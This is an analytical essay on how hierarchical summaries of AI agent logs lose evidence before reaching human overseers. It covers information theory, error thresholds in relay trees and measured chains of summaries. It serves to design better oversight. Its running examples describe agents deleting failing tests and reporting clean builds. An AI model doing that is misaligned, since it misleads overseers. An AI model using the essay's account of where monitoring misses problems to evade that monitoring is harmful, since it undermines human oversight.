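*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a version of GPT-6 that repeatedly rewrote a summary of its sessions with a user. After session 8, the summary was 340 words long and named the user's favorite skincare brand at word 136. After session 30, it was 1,255 words long, and the brand appeared at word 1,164. Each of the next five rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the program cut 159 to 630 words from the end of each, and the brand disappeared. The brand was lost because added text had pushed it toward the end, although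 it was no harder to summarize than before.

Longer sources have a similar effect. *Gavel* (2026) tested language models on summaries of 100 legal cases. As the cases got longer, the summaries contained a much smaller share of the key facts, but the accuracy of what they stated held steady or improved. For the longest cases, all the models wrote much shorter summaries than people did.

A pyramid of summaries can compress far more than the human-written meeting summaries in *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026), which keep about one token in 160. If each of the 10,000 logs is as long as one of OpenAI's 600-token passages, a top summary of 192 tokens keeps about one token in 31,000.

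### The least loss at a given length

*Rate–distortion theory*, a branch of information theory that goes back to Claude Shannon, describes how short a message can be if the receiver tolerates some loss. The *rate* is the length of the message. The *distortion* is a score for how much the receiver loses, and whoever applies the theory has to choose how to calculate it. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate at which any method can keep the average distortion at or below D.

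For the running example, let the distortion be the number of problem logs that the top summary omits, and suppose it never names a clean one. The ten problem logs could be any of about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten, so identifying all ten takes log₂(2.7 × 10³³) ≈ 111 bits. If the summary names nine of them, the tenth could be any of the other 9,991 logs, which leaves 13 bits of uncertainty. Naming nine therefore takes at least 111 − 13 = 98 bits.

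| Problem logs not named | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 111 bits |
| 1 | 98 bits |
| 5 | 52 bits |
| 10 | 0 bits |

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapt the theory to summaries. In ordinary compression, the receiver rebuilds the original from the compressed file, so the file itself can look like gibberish. People read a summary as it stands, so Arda and Yener define distortion as a score d(S,T) for how badly the summary S represents the text T. Their *summarizer rate–distortion function* is

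R_S(D) = min I(S;T | length of T) / (average length of T)

where the minimum is over all summarizers with an average distortion of at most D. They count the information in tokens rather than bits, which makes R_S(D) a fraction of the source's length. A summary of a given length has only so many possible wordings and can carry only so much information about its source. No summarizer can therefore keep the average distortion to D with summaries shorter than this fraction.

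Computing the function for real text requires a way to score distortion. Arda and Yener use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They define distortion as the squared distance between the embeddings of the summary and the text, and assume that embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. On 11,490 news articles, they compared the resulting curve with three older summarization models, at target lengths from 1% to 50% of the source. All three stayed above the curve, and the two trained on similar articles came closer to it than the third. The curve is less accurate at low distortion. It rises to infinite length at zero distortion, although a copy of the article would have zero distortion at finite length.

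An overseer should not want a summarizer that reaches this curve, because problems are rare and such a summarizer tends to drop rare features. Under the Gaussian assumption, the ideal summary uses its length for the features that vary most across texts and omits any feature whose variance falls below a threshold. A feature present in half of all logs has a variance of 0.25, while one present in 1 log in 1,000 has a variance of 0.001. If the two affect the embedding equally, the ideal summary loses the rare feature long before the common one as it gets shorter.

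Embeddings are also a weak guide to accuracy. *Focus On Facts* (2026) compared the embeddings of 1,600 news summaries with those of their sources and found that similarity correlated at only 0.21 with expert ratings of factual consistency. For an embedding model trained to be more sensitive to facts, the correlation was 0.02, possibly because the model gave faithful summaries lower scores when they left things out.

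### Counting unanswered questions

*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025) scores a summary more directly, defining distortion as the share of a document's questions that the summary cannot help to answer.

In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) sort questions by level of detail. GPT-5.2 breaks a passage of about 5,000 tokens into statements that range from its main point to its details, and turns each statement into multiple-choice questions. The tested models then summarize the passage at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1-mini tries to answer the questions from each summary alone.

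The best possible curve is easy to calculate, because a summary that answers k of the N questions at one level of detail must be at least as long as the k shortest statements combined. This ideal distortion never rises as summaries get longer, because a longer summary can contain everything in a shorter one. Gong and colleagues found that the measured distortion of GPT-4.1-mini's summaries sometimes did rise with length, and they suggest that the additional text may have contained inconsistencies or inventions that confused the model answering the questions. Small models did about as well as large ones below 300 words but gained little from having more than 500.

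These curves come from example passages, so some of the bumps may be noise. Still, an operator can't assume that doubling a summary's length will lower its miss rate, and should measure the rate at the length in use. For each length, Claypoole and colleagues plot the best result at that length or any shorter one. A curve drawn that way can't rise, so it would hide cases where a longer summary does worse.

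The ideal curve is also biased against problems that need long explanations, which matters for oversight. It gives all questions at a level the same weight, so the most efficient summary answers those with the shortest answers first. A problem that takes 30 words to explain would be among the last things included.

### Room for ten problems

Naming the ten problem logs takes 111 bits, or about one line of text if each log is listed by a four-digit number. OpenAI's limit of 192 tokens leaves about 19 tokens, or 14 words, for each problem. That is enough for "Log 4417: deleted a failing payment test, then reported a clean build." The lower levels have even more room per problem, because nearly every first-level summary covers at most one.

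The summaries in the running example are therefore long enough, provided that every summarizer knows what counts as a problem. The difficulty is selecting the problems, because the other 9,990 logs also contain plenty to write about. Length would matter if problems were more common. Naming 100 problem logs takes about 800 bits, which 192 tokens could hold in an efficient code, but 100 log numbers in ordinary digits would probably not fit, even without descriptions. An operator can avoid this by letting the top summary grow with the number of problems.

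Four levels of summary need not lose more information than one. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, study when compression in several stages can match direct compression. They prove that it always can if the source fully determines the answer the reader wants, as when a log alone is enough to establish whether it contains a problem. In small numerical examples, the loss was typically a tenth to a hundredth of the information processed, or less. These results concern the best possible compression at every stage, and real summarizers may fall well short of that.

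*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) shows how much it matters what a summary keeps. In its tests, a language model wrote a memory of a session that contained a governing rule and a wrong conclusion that had drifted from it. One prompt asked for a plain summary, and another asked the model to keep whatever someone would need to recompute the results, without identifying the rule. As the space for the memory shrank, the share of trials in which a reader could recover the right value from the plain summary fell from 46% to zero. With the second prompt, it stayed between 56% and 82%, and those memories were shorter. The plain summaries kept the wrong conclusion and eye-catching distractions but dropped the dull rule. In up to 39% of trials, they led the reader to repeat the wrong value, whereas a reader with an empty memory always declined to answer.

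Without such instructions, a summary keeps what the model ranks as important. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize research texts and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words, and tracked which questions remained answerable as the summaries got shorter. Summaries of medical trials included the subject of the study even at ten words, but mostly included statistical significance only at 100 words or more. All three physicians who rated the questions gave statistical results the highest importance rating.

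Each model's priorities hardly changed from run to run, with an average correlation of 0.98. But they correlated at only 0.24 with experts' ratings of importance, and a baseline that picked text at random scored 0.22. The experts also disagreed with one another, especially about astrophysics papers, which limits how high any model could score. When the models rated the importance of the questions, their ratings correlated at 0.33 with what they kept in their summaries. A model's importance ratings are therefore a poor guide to what it will leave out. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may match experts better. If the newer models' priorities are as stable, two runs of the same summarizer with the same prompt will mostly omit the same things.

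### Problems that nobody specified

Telling the summarizers what to look for works only for problems that someone has thought of. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on the memory of long-running agents, gives a simple argument for this limit. Suppose two logs differ in one detail and a summarizer gives both the same summary. Anyone who later uses only the summary to answer a question about that detail has to give the same answer for both logs, so at least one answer will be wrong.

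For example, one agent may have copied customer records to a temporary folder while another worked on them in place. Both logs are summarized as "The agent processed the customer records." A month later, the company discovers that outsiders could read the folder, but the summaries don't show which agent made the copy. Even a perfect summarizer could not have known to keep that detail, because the context that made it important did not yet exist.

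*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (2024) accordingly defines separate rate–distortion curves for a compressor that knows the question and one that doesn't. The compressor that knows the question can never do worse, since it could ignore the question. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) gives an extreme example of what a compressor can discard when it knows the question. If a source consists of two unrelated parts, the most compact summary for a question about the first part contains no information about the second. A pyramid tuned perfectly to a list of known problems could likewise lose every problem not on the list.

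Unforeseen problems are also likely to involve the kinds of detail that summarizers drop. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) mentions exact values, rejected options, negations and timestamps, and *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds edge cases and exceptions to general rules. "All tests pass, except one that the agent removed" contains such an exception.

Training may not correct this. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning for summarizing agents' histories rewards low average distortion, while short memories fail mostly on rare questions. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in hospital summaries, estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record and separately checks whether the summary covers it. This separates reasonable cuts from harmful omissions, but the estimates come from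 past summaries, so the method could rate an unfamiliar kind of danger as unimportant.

### A model of crowding

A problem that no instruction covers has to compete for space with every ordinary finding. Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models this competition for teams of AI agents that report upward through a tree. The chance that a finding survives one level depends on the fan-in b:

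r(b) = C · b^(−δ)

C is the chance that an item survives when it is the only one, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as the number of items grows. At δ = 0 the number of items has no effect, and at δ = 1 doubling it halves each item's chance.

Suppose N findings pass through L levels that all have the same fan-in. Then bᴸ = N, and the chance of surviving every level is

r(b)ᴸ = Cᴸ · b^(−δL) = Cᴸ · N^(−δ)

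Multiplying by N gives the expected number of findings that reach the top:

Cᴸ · N^(1−δ)

The second factor is the same for every pyramid, because merging fewer items at a time reduces crowding at each level but requires more levels, and the two effects cancel exactly. That leaves only the factor C for each level. C can't exceed 1, because one finding can't turn into two, so a single level always delivers the most findings.

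The result is even simpler if r(b) = 1/b, so that each summary keeps one item on average. The top summary then contains one finding on average, regardless of the number of findings or the shape of the tree. At each level, a summarizer receives b items with an average of one finding each, keeps each finding with probability 1/b, and so passes on an average of one. A check on 20,000 random irregular trees confirmed this. In the running example, if every log contains one finding and summarizers don't favor problems, the one surviving finding would be a problem in one run out of 1,000.

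### How He measured the constants

The data for δ come from 600 records of AI research agents that ran web searches, received about ten results per search and then chose pages to open. For each of 98,768 new results, the data include how many results the agent had already collected and whether it ever used the new one. Later results might go unused because less time remained, so the analysis compared only results with similar numbers of later chances to be used. The more results an agent already had, the less likely it was to use a new one, with δ = 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.38). Two other estimates, one from citations in the final answers and one from totals for each record, were about 0.40.

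C comes from a different measurement on 16,082 search steps. A result counted as carried forward if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. The search returned only one result in 550 of these steps, and the agent carried that result forward 57.1% of the time, so C = 0.571.

With these constants, about 46 of 10,000 ordinary findings reach the top through four levels, and about 249 through one. At δ = 0.40, the figures would be 27 and 143.

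A problem that gets no special treatment has a 0.46% chance of surviving four levels and a 2.5% chance of surviving one. The chance that at least one of the ten problems reaches the overseer is about 4.5% with four levels and 22% with one. For nine of the ten to get through four levels, δ could be no higher than 0.011, about a thirtieth of the measured value, even if a lone item always survived (C = 1).

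### Testing the model

The constants describe what a research agent finds useful. An agent may ignore a search result because it correctly judged the result irrelevant, and He acknowledges that such results count against C. A summarizer told to report deleted tests might keep nearly all mentions of them while dropping most other information. The survival rates above therefore apply only to problems that look like ordinary findings.

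The two constants also measure different things, since C is the chance that the agent mentions a result immediately and δ describes whether it ever uses one as its context fills up. Agents immediately mentioned about a third of the results whether a search returned 5 or 41. For ten results, the measured rate was 35.4%, while the formula gives 26%. A summarizer that starts afresh with ten items is closer to the immediate case. At 35.4% per level, 157 findings would survive four levels instead of 46, and the advantage of a single level would shrink from more than fivefold to about 1.6-fold.

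The model also assumes, with the opposite effect, that crowding depends on b, the number of summaries a level merges, regardless of how many findings each one contains. By the fourth level of the running example, the ten summaries contain about 178 findings, but the model treats each finding as if it were one of only ten competing for space. If crowding depended on the number of findings instead, only about ten would reach the top. He notes that a whole report is not the same kind of item as a single search result, and that using one pair of constants for all levels is an idealization.

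The model also assumes that findings survive independently. If all the summarizers favor the same findings, such as problems that are obvious at every level, more findings will reach the top than the formula predicts. He expects real summarizers to drop related findings in groups, which would make the measured δ too low.

Finally, the single-level reader may not exist. It would have to read all 10,000 logs, or 6 million tokens, in one pass, while the measurements of δ stop at 564 search results. It would also have to write a long report, because a 192-token report would have less than one token for each of 249 findings.

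The advantage of a single level depends on the power law holding for batches as large as 10,000 items. If summaries instead fill up, so that a summarizer given b items keeps b/(1 + b/12) of them, a single reader of 10,000 items would keep at most 12. Four levels with a fan-in of ten would keep 885, if the upper summaries were long enough to hold them. He recommends a fan-in as wide as a summarizer can handle with almost no loss. An operator could find that width by planting test problems in batches of 5, 10, 20 and 50 logs and checking where the miss rate starts to rise.

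### The case for more levels

Depth has a benefit that He calls integrity. In a team of agents, only the top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so an error that gets into it stays there. With one level, the top agent reads all N items. With L levels of equal fan-in, it reads only N^(1/L). If each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that no error reaches the top agent is

(1 − ε)^(N^(1/L))

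The table applies this to 10,000 findings with ε = 2%. Its last column shows the quantity to maximize, which is the number of findings multiplied by the chance that the top context stays free of errors.

| Levels | Items per summary | Findings at the top | Chance of no error at the top | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 249 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 142 | 13% | 19 |
| 3 | 22 | 81 | 65% | 53 |
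| 4 | 10 | 46 | 82% | 38 |

Three levels are best. The optimum is two levels for 100 findings and only four for a million. For the coding agents in He's data, it is two for a typical session and three for the longest 1%. The full model adds a penalty for misunderstood instructions, since about one in 16 instructions went wrong in records of agent teams. The table omits this penalty because an operator can give every summarizer the same written instructions.

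The integrity formula is harsh because it treats a single error as a complete failure. He considers this its most likely fault. With a less severe penalty, fewer levels would be best. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, two levels score better than three even under the current formula.

A more basic objection for summaries is that an error in a lower agent's context disappears with that agent only if it stays out of the agent's report. A first-level summarizer that invents a problem writes it into its summary, and the next level may pass it on as if it were real. The top summarizer reads only ten items, but each may contain errors from any of the 1,000 logs beneath it. Extra levels protect the top summarizer only as far as the summarizers in between filter out errors, and a summarizer that cannot check the logs has little basis for telling an invented problem from a real one.

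## Problems with evidence in many places

A *single-trace problem*, such as one deleted payment test, appears in only one log, so merging that log with others can't strengthen the evidence and may lose it. A *many-trace problem* leaves weak traces in many logs. For example, an update to a shared testing tool might make it skip some tests and report that they passed. Tests in the affected logs would finish suspiciously quickly, but tests also finish quickly for harmless reasons, so no single log can prove the problem, though thousands together can. When a summarizer merges several of these logs, the errors in their evidence partly cancel. The top summary can't contain more information than all the logs together, but it can be far more reliable than any one of them.

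### A vote at every level

The simplest model reduces every log and every summary to a yes-or-no answer to one question, such as whether the testing tool is faulty. Each log's answer is right slightly more often than not. Each answer flips with probability ε on its way to the next level, for example because a summarizer misreads it. The summarizer then passes on whichever answer it received more often.

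The *bias* of an answer, μ, is the chance that it is right minus the chance that it is wrong, so an answer that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2. Flips multiply the bias by 1 − 2ε. If three independent answers each have bias u, their majority has bias (3u − u³)/2, which is about 1.5u when u is small. One level with a fan-in of three therefore multiplies a small bias by

1.5 × (1 − 2ε)

This is greater than 1 only if ε is below 1/6. The table shows how often the answer is right when each log is right 60% of the time.

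| Levels | Logs covered | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 65% | 62% | 59% |
| 2 | 9 | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| 4 | 81 | 90% | 69% | 56% |
| 8 | 6,561 | almost 100% | 83% | 54% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100% | 94% | 50% |

The one-sixth threshold comes from John von Neumann, who asked in the 1950s whether unreliable parts could make up a reliable computer. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a short proof. In this version the flip happens after the vote, which does not change the threshold. If each of three inputs is wrong with probability p, the output is wrong with probability

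ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

The vote helps if this is less than p. Subtracting p and dividing by 1 − 2p, which is positive when p is below ½, leaves (1 − 2ε)p² − (1 − 2ε)p + ε. This is negative for some p only if its discriminant, (1 − 2ε)(1 − 6ε), is positive, which requires ε < 1/6.

Sun extends the threshold to larger votes, giving 23.3% for a fan-in of five and 29.7% for nine. A vote of ten with ties broken at random is exactly as accurate as a vote of nine, so the 29.7% threshold also applies to the running example. If each of the 10,000 logs is right 55% of the time and 10% of answers flip at every level, the top answer is right 96% of the time. If 40% flip, it is right only 50.3% of the time.

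### Message fidelity and shared errors

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, published in January 2026, develop this model for teams of AI agents. They describe each merge by its fan-in, b, and two further quantities:

- The *message fidelity*, γ(m), equals 1 − 2ε. Here m is the length of a message in tokens, not the miss rate, and longer messages are assumed to flip less often.
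- The *shared-failure correlation*, ρ, is the chance that all the answers arriving at a merge are copies of one answer. Otherwise they are independent.

Let g be the factor by which a majority of b independent answers multiplies a small bias. For odd b,

g = b × C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2^(b − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives 1.5 for a fan-in of three and 2.46 for nine. Copies add nothing to a vote, so the overall factor for one level is

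α_ρ = γ(m) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)g)

Liu and colleagues prove that if α_ρ is at most 1, the bias fades to zero as levels are added, however reliable the logs were. If α_ρ is above 1, any positive bias moves toward a fixed value, which is below 1 unless messages are perfect. The bias levels off because a majority vote gains less as its inputs improve, so losses from flips eventually balance the gain, and more logs or levels no longer help.

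Shared errors can move a pyramid across this boundary. With 10% flips, a fan-in of three stops working at ρ = 0.5, while a fan-in of ten works up to about 0.83. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.56 among three frontier models. At that ρ, α_ρ is 0.98 for a fan-in of three and 1.31 for a fan-in of ten. But those models judged the same texts, and if summarizers read different logs, their errors could be less correlated.

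The model probably understates the harm from shared errors, because it keeps ρ the same at every level. With perfect messages, it predicts that enough levels will remove every error, even if ρ is 0.9. Suppose one language model writes all the summaries, and there is a 10% chance that it treats suspiciously fast tests as normal. If it does, its summaries will be wrong at every level of the pyramid, so voting cannot bring the error rate at the top below 10%.

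The difficulty is easier to see in a second version of the theory, in which agents estimate a number and each merge takes an average. Let v be the mean squared error of one agent's estimate. Liu and colleagues find that the error can't fall below ρv when a single reader averages everything, but falls to zero when a tree does the averaging with perfect messages. Yet averaging equal groups and then averaging the results gives the same number as averaging everything at once. The tree looks better only because the theory keeps ρ the same at every level, whereas averages that contain a common error would correlate more strongly at each higher level.

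Liu and colleagues tested the boundary only in synthetic simulations. They set the fan-in to five, fidelity to 0.6 and the starting bias to 0.05, and varied ρ from 0 to 0.8. Across 50,000 simulated outcomes, the results closely matched the formula for trees of 10 and 30 levels, with a transition near ρ = 0.24 that was sharper in the deeper tree. Since the simulation used the same assumptions as the theorem, this confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that it fits language models. As evidence of that fit, they cite an outside evaluation of agent teams that found similar general patterns, such as diminishing returns when a single agent is already strong.

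The boundary between shrinking and growing bias also matters less in shallow pyramids. Over four levels, a bias that shrinks by 2% per level is still at 92% of its starting value, and one that grows by 2% per level reaches only 108%. With a fan-in of five, ten levels are enough to cover nearly ten million logs.

### Chain, star and tree

Liu and colleagues compare three arrangements. In a *chain*, one answer passes from agent to agent and nobody adds evidence, so its bias after L steps is γᴸμ₀, where μ₀ is the initial bias. This is the same law as for independent errors with equal rates of misses and false alarms. In a *star*, one reader receives all the answers directly. A *tree* merges answers level by level, like the pyramid of summaries.

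A star with unlimited reading capacity is provably never worse than a tree, because its reader can simulate the tree's merges, just as anyone with a source can simulate a summary of it. A tree is useful only when the reader can't take everything in. If the reader's context holds W tokens and each message has m tokens, a star can include at most W/m messages, whereas a tree that merges b messages at a time needs room for only those b.

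The table compares them for logs that are right 55% of the time and a flip rate of 10% per step.

| Arrangement | Logs used | Top answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of four steps | 1 | 52% |
| Tree, four levels, fan-in of 10 | 10,000 | 96% |
| Tree, two levels, fan-in of 100 | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| Star | 1,000 | 99% |

A star with a tenth of the logs beats the four-level tree, and about 470 randomly chosen logs would be enough to match it. At 192 tokens per message, this sample is about 90,000 tokens, which many language models can read at once. For a fault spread evenly over the logs, the operator of a four-level pyramid would therefore do better to merge more reports at a time or read a sample in one pass.

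The operator can also choose between reading more logs and reading each one more carefully. Liu and colleagues describe this choice with two exponents. In a tree, the bias grows as Nˢ while it is small, where N is the number of logs and s = log α_ρ / log b. A single agent's bias grows as xᵝ, where x is the amount of computation it receives. If s is greater than β and the budget is large enough, a tree of many agents beats one agent that gets the whole budget, at least until the tree approaches its limit.

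For majority votes, s provably can't exceed ½. In the running example, with 10% flips and independent errors, it is about 0.29, so ten times as many logs only double a small bias. If more computation improves a single reading faster than adding logs does, the operator should examine fewer logs more thoroughly. This advice would be dangerous for single-trace problems, because the overseer would never hear about one in a log that nobody read.

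### What one-bit reports lose

Engineers had studied similar trees for networks of sensors. In a *relay tree*, sensors at the bottom look for the same event, relays merge their yes-or-no reports, and a center at the top decides. *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2011) analyzes trees that merge reports in pairs. The chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially in the square root of the number of sensors. In a star, where every sensor reports directly to the center, it falls exponentially in the number itself. With 10,000 logs in place of sensors, the square root is only 100. The relays in this model make no mistakes, so the whole difference comes from reducing two reports to one bit at every merge.

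Merges that combine more reports lose less evidence. *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2012) shows that with majority votes and a fan-in of ten, the exponent grows as N to the power log₁₀ 5, or about N^0.7. For four levels, which cover 10,000 logs, this is 5⁴ = 625. Five wrong reports out of ten are enough to tie a vote, so 625 wrong logs in the right places could make the top-level result wrong, if every tie also goes the wrong way. If all 10,000 logs were counted in a single vote, 5,000 would have to be wrong to reach a tie.

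Other voting rules can't improve on this by much. *Subexponential convergence for information aggregation on regular trees* (Kanoria and Montanari, 2011) proves that with yes-or-no messages, no combination of rules can make the exponent grow faster than ((b + 1)/2)ᴸ. For the running example, this limit is 5.5⁴, or about 915, up to a constant factor.

Missing reports do more damage near the top. In *Error Probability Bounds for Binary Relay Trees with Crummy Sensors*, Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues (2011) find that the √N rate holds for any fixed chance that a sensor sends nothing. Relays and links can also fail, and in *Detection Performance in Balanced Binary Relay Trees with Node and Link Failures*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2012) prove that the rate then holds only if failures become rare very quickly toward the top. If pₖ is the failure probability at level k, log(1/pₖ) has to grow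 at least as fast as 2^(k/2), which means roughly squaring the probability every two levels. For example, a 10% probability at one level should fall to about 1% two levels higher and 0.01% two levels above that.

A given miss rate does the same damage at any level when a problem leaves only one trace and there are no false alarms. But when a problem leaves many traces, an operator should put the most reliable summarizers at the top, where each lost report represents thousands of logs and there are the fewest summaries to write.

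A running summary resembles a *tandem network*, in which each sensor combines its own observation with the message from the sensor before it. Kanoria and Montanari review the main results. Hellman and Cover proved that the chance of error can't approach zero, however many sensors there are, if every message is yes or no, every sensor follows the same rule, and there is a fixed limit on how strong any one observation can be. A one-bit memory can't record whether a suspicion is based on one log or a thousand, so a few misleading logs in a row can overturn it in either case. With at least three possible messages and rules that vary along the line, the error can approach zero, but much more slowly than in a star.

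### Broadcasting on trees

The problem of *broadcasting on trees* has almost the same threshold but runs in the opposite direction. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) analyzes a version in which one random bit starts at the top. Each branch copies the bit downward and flips it with probability ε, and a reader then tries to recover the original from all the copies at the bottom. In a pyramid of summaries, the evidence starts at the bottom, errors occur on the way up, and the overseer sees only the top.

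Evans and colleagues prove that the bottom of a very deep tree still contains information about the original bit if

b(1 − 2ε)² > 1

and that the information vanishes if the left side is below 1. For a fan-in of three, the threshold is a flip rate of 21.1%. A simple majority of all the copies works up to the same rate. Taking majorities level by level works only below 16.7%, von Neumann's one-sixth, because the two problems lead to the same equations. For flip rates between 16.7% and 21.1%, the information is therefore still there, but a reader who reduces each group of copies to one bit loses it.

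They also conjecture that any level-by-level method with a fixed number of bits per node fails at a lower flip rate than a reader who sees all the copies. Computing the overall majority takes more bits at higher levels, because each node has to store a count that grows with the number of copies below it. This suggests that summaries should pass on counts instead of verdicts.

### When a majority hides a true warning

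A majority vote assumes that all the logs are evidence about the same question. This is wrong for single-trace problems, which appear in only one log. If one log in ten records a deleted test, the nine harmless logs are not evidence against the deletion, but a summarizer that counts them as votes will leave it out.

When a language model summarizes by describing what is typical, the effect is the same as a majority vote, even though the model doesn't literally count votes. A summarizer that turns "nine agents ran their tests normally and one deleted a test" into "the agents ran their tests" reports only what the majority did. Liu and colleagues did not examine whether models do this, and they describe their theory as a way to identify bottlenecks rather than a faithful simulation of agents.

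An alternative is to pass on a warning if any input contains one. The table compares the two rules for the 10,000 logs when each summary contains only a yes or a no. At every level, a summarizer misses 5% of the warnings it reads and mistakenly detects a warning in a fraction f of the items without one.

| What the logs contain | Majority warns | Any-warning rule warns, f = 0.1% | Any-warning rule warns, f = 0.001% |
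|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | about 0% | over 99% | 9% |
| A problem in one log | about 0% | over 99% | 83% |
| Traces of a fault in 20% of logs | about 0% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Traces of a fault in 80% of logs | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The majority rule, whose figures are the same at both values of f, misses both the single problem and a fault that shows in 2,000 logs. This weakness doesn't appear in the standard model, which assumes that each log is right more often than not. Real faults may leave traces in only a minority of logs, and a majority vote then removes those traces at the first level or two. Even with no reading errors, a warning can win every vote on the way up only if at least 6⁴ = 1,296 logs contain it, in the right places.

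The any-warning rule finds both kinds of problem, but with f at 0.1% it also flags nearly every clean batch. To keep the share of clean batches flagged below 10%, we would need a summarizer that invents at most about one warning per 90,000 items it reads. The rule is more practical when summaries identify the log behind each warning, because the overseer would then receive about ten false reports and could check them.

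When a problem leaves traces in many logs, combining the two rules can work better than using either alone. Suppose m = 5%, f = 0.1%, a fault leaves traces in 20% of logs, and 1% of logs show the same signs for harmless reasons. If first-level summarizers report any trace and the upper three levels take majorities, the top summary contains a warning in over 99% of batches with the fault and under 0.1% of those without it. But the second level would still drop a problem that appeared in only one log, because most first-level summaries wouldn't mention it.

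The pairwise relay trees that Zhang and colleagues studied use a similar combination. A relay warns if either input does when misses are more common than false alarms, and only if both do when false alarms are more common. Starting from the same 20% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, with no reading errors, four levels of the first rule cut the miss rate from 80% to 2.8% but raise the false alarm rate to 15%. The rules then alternate, and after eight levels, which cover 256 logs, both error rates are below 0.4%. A majority vote would not help here, because two reports either agree or tie.

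These combinations depend on knowing roughly how many logs a fault affects, which an operator can't know for an unforeseen fault. Summaries can avoid this requirement by including a count of the logs beneath them that show a given sign. The count in the top summary is then about 2,000 when the fault is present and 100 when it is absent, and the overseer can decide what is unusual. A number up to 10,000 takes only about 14 bits, and ordinary software can add the counts without errors. Kanoria and Montanari's results support this approach, since a larger set of possible messages lets the error fall almost as fast as in a star.

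However, one branch of the pyramid can distort a total more easily than it can distort level-by-level voting. Suppose a fault makes 55% of logs look suspicious, compared with 45% normally, and one branch of 1,000 logs reports nothing suspicious. The expected total falls from 5,500 to 4,950, which is less than half of the 10,000 logs, so a reader who checks only for a majority will usually conclude that there is no fault. Voting at every level limits that branch to one vote in ten at the top, and with 10% flips the top answer is still right 91% of the time. *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?* (2015) proves a related result for broadcasting on trees: level-by-level majority can recover the original bit even when an adversary controls entire branches, provided the noise stays below a threshold. A summary that lists the ten branch counts separately would give the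 overseer the same protection, because a zero would stand out among nine counts near 550.

Counts don't help with a problem that appears in only one trace. One deleted payment test raises a total from 100 to 101, which nobody would notice, so the summary has to mention the deletion separately.

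## What measured chains of summaries show

Three measurements can distinguish the models: the share of identified facts that survive each level, the chance that a fact which has survived so far also survives the next level, and the share that survive when someone summarizes the source directly to the same length. The direct summary is a control, needed because text usually gets shorter at every level. Without it, we can't tell whether a fact disappeared because five summarizers handled it or because the last summary had no room for it.

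| Model | Chance of surviving the next level | Chain compared with a direct summary of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact has the same survival rate | Constant | Keeps fewer facts |
| Some facts are plain and others nearly invisible | Rises | Keeps slightly fewer, or as many |
| Only the available space matters | Falls as summaries get shorter | Keeps as many |

Testing whether facts disappear together also requires the number of facts that survive in each run. An average of five out of ten can occur if each fact has an independent 50% chance of surviving, or if all ten survive in half the runs and none survive in the other half.

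Few experiments report all of this. The experiments below also follow only one text or one agent's record, whereas a pyramid merges ten texts at a time, so they are better evidence on how errors build up over levels than on what gets lost when several logs must fit into one summary.

### Medical abstracts passed from person to person

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) ran the clearest experiment with people in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. They took 16 abstracts of about 2,000 characters from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and started eight chains from each. In each chain, one online worker shortened the abstract to about 1,000 characters, another shortened that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. For each of the five lengths, eight more workers summarized each abstract directly, which gave 128 chain summaries and 128 controls per length.

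The researchers then wrote out the main facts of each abstract, about nine per abstract, and had three workers grade how well each summary conveyed each fact:

- A: the summary captures the whole fact.
- B: it captures the essence but omits significant detail.
- C: it omits the fact or barely conveys it.
- D: it contradicts the fact.

The three graders disagreed in a third of cases, and the researchers reviewed all the grades by hand. They also searched the summaries for keyphrases from the abstract, such as "coffee" and "mortality". This is easier than grading, but it can't show whether a summary still makes the same claim about coffee.

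At every length, the chains kept fewer keyphrases than the controls, and a smaller share of their facts were graded A. The gap in contradictions tended to widen as the summaries got shorter. Chains and controls had the same amount of space, so the extra passes must have caused further losses. This rules out the model in which only space matters. It also shows that these summarizers fell short of the ideal compressors that Charvin and colleagues studied, for which several stages can do as well as one.

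The chains did the most harm to conclusions, which are what most readers want from an abstract. At a given length, the chains conveyed the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the controls. In the 64-character summaries, conclusions made up 4% of the A-grade facts in the chains and 13% in the controls, while facts about the participants made up 29% in the chains and 14% in the controls. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the analysis accounted for smoking and other factors. One chain gradually lost this subtlety, and its last summary contradicted the study.

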